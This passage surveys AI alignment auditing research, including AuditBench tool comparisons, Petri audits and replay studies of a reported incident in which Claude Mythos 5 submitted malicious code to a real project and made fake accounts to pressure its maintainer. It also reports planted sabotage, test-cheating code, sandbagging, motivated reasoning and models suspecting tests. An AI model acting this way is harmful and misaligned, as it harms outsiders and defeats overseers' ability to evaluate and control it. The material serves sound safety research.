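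White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest group of models, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on transcripts with supervised training against confession, and did 3 to 4 points worse than default chat on models trained with KTO.

Internal evidence can help an agent find a planted behaviour. In one case, the model criticises proposals to regulate AI, but only when someone discusses specific legislation. In the easiest version, the default agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it did so in 8 of 16. The tool recorded which features were active on 50 general questions and filtered out those that concerned grammar or had no common theme. The remaining features included ones for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy until it noticed a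 bias against regulation that did not extend to other fields.

The auditor used the autoencoder to find the topic and conversation to establish the behaviour. Other tools worked better on the same model. Audits succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations. They succeeded in 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling, and in as many with scaffolded text completion.

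No white-box tool helped with the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. These messages gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treats people from different companies, and the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

### Why agents fail to use good evidence

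Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by asking a classifier whether the tools' outputs contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the problem is that agents don't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. When the agent could prefill the target's response, it often chose opening words the target would probably have used anyway.

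A tool can also distract the investigator agent. Petri is an open-source auditing agent that turns short instructions into long conversations, which a second model then scores for concerning behaviour. For AuditBench, Petri ran its 106 standard scenarios three times on each target, and the investigator could read the 50 highest-scoring conversations. This raised successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 on a model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, but successes fell from 60 to 37 on a model that withholds information to protect animals. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of these investigators used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

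An agent may not recognise what the right evidence means even when it sees it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the expected test answers. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The classifier in the separate test had an easier task, because it was given the planted behaviour and only had to judge whether the evidence pointed to it.

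### False confessions under steering

Honesty steering was the most harmful tool. Sheshadri and colleagues recorded the target's activations on an honest and a deceptive answer to the same prompt, and used the difference to change the activations in later conversations:

h′ = h + 0.75 · (h_honest − h_deceptive).

For each question, the agent saw a normal reply and one steered towards honesty. Steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and agents treated the difference between the two replies as a clue. Even on the easiest group of models, honesty steering reduced agents' success by 11 points compared with default chat.

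The researchers had chosen the steering strength of 0.75 by testing 12 practice models and measuring how often steered replies gave evidence of the planted behaviour while remaining coherent. This procedure doesn't penalise false confessions. Steered replies also come from a model with altered activations, so an auditor has to check any confession against the behaviour of the unaltered model.

### Petri with a human auditor

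In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (January 2026) tested the process that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations with each of these models and with each of two harmless ones. A human auditor then had two hours to tell the saboteurs from the harmless models, and got all five right.

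The auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs from Petri's reports and average scores alone. Summaries of individual conversations nearly always mentioned the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when Petri combined them. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, hardly different from a harmless model's. The auditor found the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

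Petri's conversations are also artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Anthropic's fellows programme gave the auditing agent system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. Its audits then won 32.8% of realism comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the rate at which models cheated on tasks did not change significantly. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which gave Petri different resources for auditing coding agents, concludes that results can depend on the context the auditor receives.

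### Training a model to report on itself

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Introspection Adapters*. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small set of extra weights that made each copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can add these weights to a new model made from the same original and ask it what it has learned.

On the first version of AuditBench, agents with this tool succeeded in 59% of audits, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. These figures predate the revision, so we can't compare the adapter's 59% with the 58.0% for text completion. Shenoy and colleagues list the adapter separately from the white-box tools, but it requires access to the weights. If we count it as white-box, black-box tools no longer have an advantage in that comparison.

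With the adapter, the replicated reward-pleasing model reported 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without it. It never mentioned its underlying objective. On Taylor's two sandbagging models, 33.0% of replies described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. A weakness of this kind of training, according to *WaXup* (2026), is that the adapter quickly memorises the models it trains on.

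### Planted flaws and accidental ones

All of these games use deliberately planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and others showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's activations in an interpretable way. AuditBench models may therefore be easier to audit, especially with white-box tools, than a model whose flaw developed gradually throughout training. The target models also keep any faults of the original Llama, and an agent gets no credit for finding them.

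In the first release of AuditBench, some of the models trained with KTO had accidentally learned to invent the user's next message after finishing a reply. The researchers discovered this by having a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours they had not planted. They traced it to their training data, where an average of 11.2% of the KTO examples contained a user's message in place of a reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

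Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found another accidental flaw while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, much like the lifeboat reply that Chowdhury and colleagues found in a different model and could not explain. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that it had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found prompts in the training data that had been translated into English but were still paired with replies in the original language.

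## Testing which details of a scenario drive a model's conduct

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced Opus 4.6's Russian replies to mismatched training data, which they could search. Outside researchers seldom have that access, but they can replay a situation in which a model failed, change one detail and see whether the model fails less often. Wallace and colleagues did much the same when they swapped or deleted words in a trigger. An agent's scenario is harder to test because it may run to many pages and the agent may fail in one run but not in the next. Researchers therefore compare how often the agent fails in each version of the scenario.

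### Comparing failure rates

Suppose an office assistant, told to free up disk space by noon, deletes a colleague's files. Researchers replay the scenario 40 times in each of four versions. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Deleted the files | Fall from the original rate | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 of 40 (60%) | – | – |
| Same request in other words | 23 of 40 (57.5%) | 2.5 points | −19 to 24 |
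| Files labelled as the colleague's | 22 of 40 (55%) | 5 points | −17 to 27 |
| No deadline | 10 of 40 (25%) | 35 points | 15 to 55 |

The interval for the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ runs is roughly

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

For the deadline, the square root is 0.103, so the interval is 35 points plus or minus 20. It excludes zero, which is good evidence that the deadline matters in this scenario. The interval for the label includes zero, but it also includes a fall of 27 points, so 40 runs are too few to show that the label makes no difference. Narrowing that interval to plus or minus 5 points would take about 750 runs of each version.

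The reworded request is a control. If rewording alone had cut the rate by 35 points, the effect of removing the deadline might also have come from the wording. Researchers who try many changes also risk false positives, because about one in 20 changes with no effect will appear to have one.

### What Claude Mythos 5 did in July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve protected data. The models had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the simulated network. It submitted malicious code to a real software project, whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and made fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the maintainer rejected the code and AISI found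 no evidence that anyone was harmed. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI identified 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it attacked because of that mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. The Institute tested this explanation and summarised the study in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

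### Sixteen clarifications and one prohibition

During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary so the model can continue without rereading everything. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used this summary to control what the model knew. They summarised the record from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas", with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications. Some gave evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, while others stated that the maintainer was out of scope or that the attack would affect real people.

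The model resumed the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator made up the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran 25 replays at each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, for a total of 225 per model. They counted a replay as a continued attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

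The formula for the interval breaks down when every run has the same result, because it then gives no uncertainty. A model with a true rate of 89% would still attack in all 25 runs about one time in 20. Three attacks in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. The two results are still much too far apart to be chance. Mythos 5 kept attacking after learning that its target was a real outsider, but an explicit prohibition usually stopped it.

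This counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it lacked information. But the edited summaries still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model got conflicting signals. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that limits on a task would normally come from the user or the system prompt, and a model might take those more seriously than a note in a summary. The clarifications could also have made the model more hesitant, but not enough to stop it, and the attack rate would still have been 100%.

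### What the model said when asked

The researchers also asked the model direct questions instead of having it resume the task. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it resumed the task with those summaries, it kept attacking at the same rate.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their conduct.

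A correct answer shows that the model can work out that the attack is harmful, but not that it does so while pursuing the task. Probes have the same limitation. In this case, the question itself may have prompted the model to consider harm. Among replays in which the models attacked, only 11% to 57% contained explicit reasoning about harm, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training for good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would need details of the training to test this.

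They also argue that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching conclusions that let it finish the task. They list 15 invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer. The most common was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, and every one supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

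The last point is weaker than it looks because the maintainer was real, so bad arguments that the maintainer was real would be harder to spot. A fairer test would include the reverse scenario, in which the model could finish its task only by treating a simulated person as real.

Better evidence comes from questioning Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 attacks with all 16 clarifications. As an attack went on, the model more often said that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had learned during these runs. In 18 runs, it judged the new information to be evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. In one run it judged the information to be evidence for a link, and in six it judged it to be neither. New evidence therefore doesn't explain the shift. The model may instead have been trying to stay consistent with what it had already done.

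### Anthropic's assessment and the wider test

In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as the Institute's study, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It counted unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic and the Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but their findings are not fully independent because they discussed them as they worked.

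XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. The Institute says its data can't settle the question.

Those data come mainly from a second experiment. Replays of one incident can't show how widely a behaviour occurs, so Järviniemi and colleagues used the auditing tool Petri to simulate 100 varied scenarios and ran eight models through them. Each scenario gave the model a permitted target and a history of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for runs where it did not, the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

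| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
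| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons, and GPT-5.5 might do worse where an attack was easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for text. The researchers ran each scenario two to five times per model. Repeated runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results, so 500 runs of 100 scenarios give less precise rates than single runs of 500 scenarios would.

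### When the model suspects a test

A model's suspicions can distort these rates in either direction. If it thinks the websites and people are fake, it may attack because it expects no harm, and the test will overstate how often it would attack real targets. It may also behave better than usual because it thinks someone is checking its conduct, in which case the test will understate the danger. Changing a scenario can also affect conduct by making the test more or less obvious. In the invented example, removing the deadline might make the request look less like a trap.

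Järviniemi and colleagues checked whether models suspected an alignment test, meaning a test of their conduct, by reading their reasoning and by asking them afterwards what the task was for. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but identified it as the task's purpose 45% of the time when asked. The newer Claude models, which attacked far less, were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. The researchers judged from transcripts that this suspicion generally led models not to attack.

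In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays. They kept Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 9% of its replays.

Suspicion of being tested has become more common since then. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

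Suspicion may not have changed the model's conduct in all of the 96% of cases, since a model can raise a possibility and then dismiss it, or might have done the same thing anyway. In the October study, most models considered in a majority of runs whether the online services were simulated, but all except GPT-6 Astra more often stated that the services were real than that they were simulated. Even a firm statement doesn't always determine what a model does. GPT-6 Astra called its results fabricated in 89% of runs and attacked in 32%, so it did both in at least a fifth of runs. In nearly all its attacks, it also reasoned about harm in the real world.

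Comparing suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones would not solve the problem, because some feature of a scenario might cause both suspicion and good behaviour. There would also be too few unsuspicious runs. If a model considered whether it was being tested in 96% of 300 runs, only 12 runs would remain. Even if it attacked in none of those 12, its true attack rate when unsuspicious could still be above 20%.

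A stronger experiment would change the model's suspicion that it is being tested and keep the rest of the scenario fixed. Researchers could add or remove an obvious sign of a test, or alter the activations that represent such a sign, as Antoun and colleagues did with triggers. But altering activations can have side effects, such as the false confessions seen under honesty steering.

### More realistic scenarios

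Another approach is to give the model less cause for suspicion. Starting from the record of a real incident seems to help, since models questioned the authenticity of their results less often in the replays than in the 100 invented scenarios. Petri's more realistic conversations did not change how often models cheated, which could mean that suspicion had little effect on the cheating or that too much suspicion remained.

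In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues simulated the work of a coding assistant inside an AI company to see whether models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models tested, though two Claude models frequently refused to take part. UK AISI warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success, and that this method might miss such sabotage. It says an important next step is to run searches that optimise for failures while keeping scenarios realistic.

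Researchers can also search records of runs that weren't staged to test the model's conduct. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. But many of the transcripts came from evaluations and training, so they don't show how often such incidents occur in ordinary use. A record also can't show what the model would have done if one detail had been different.

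### METR's review

Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version of the report made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report.

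Other AI companies face the same difficulty as Anthropic. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. She adds that when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether it simply learned to game them during training.

METR's best guess was still that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. The Institute's scenarios suggest that limited capabilities may not keep the risk low for long. When Mythos 5 held back from an attack, its main stated reason was practical obstacles, and a more capable model could overcome more of them.
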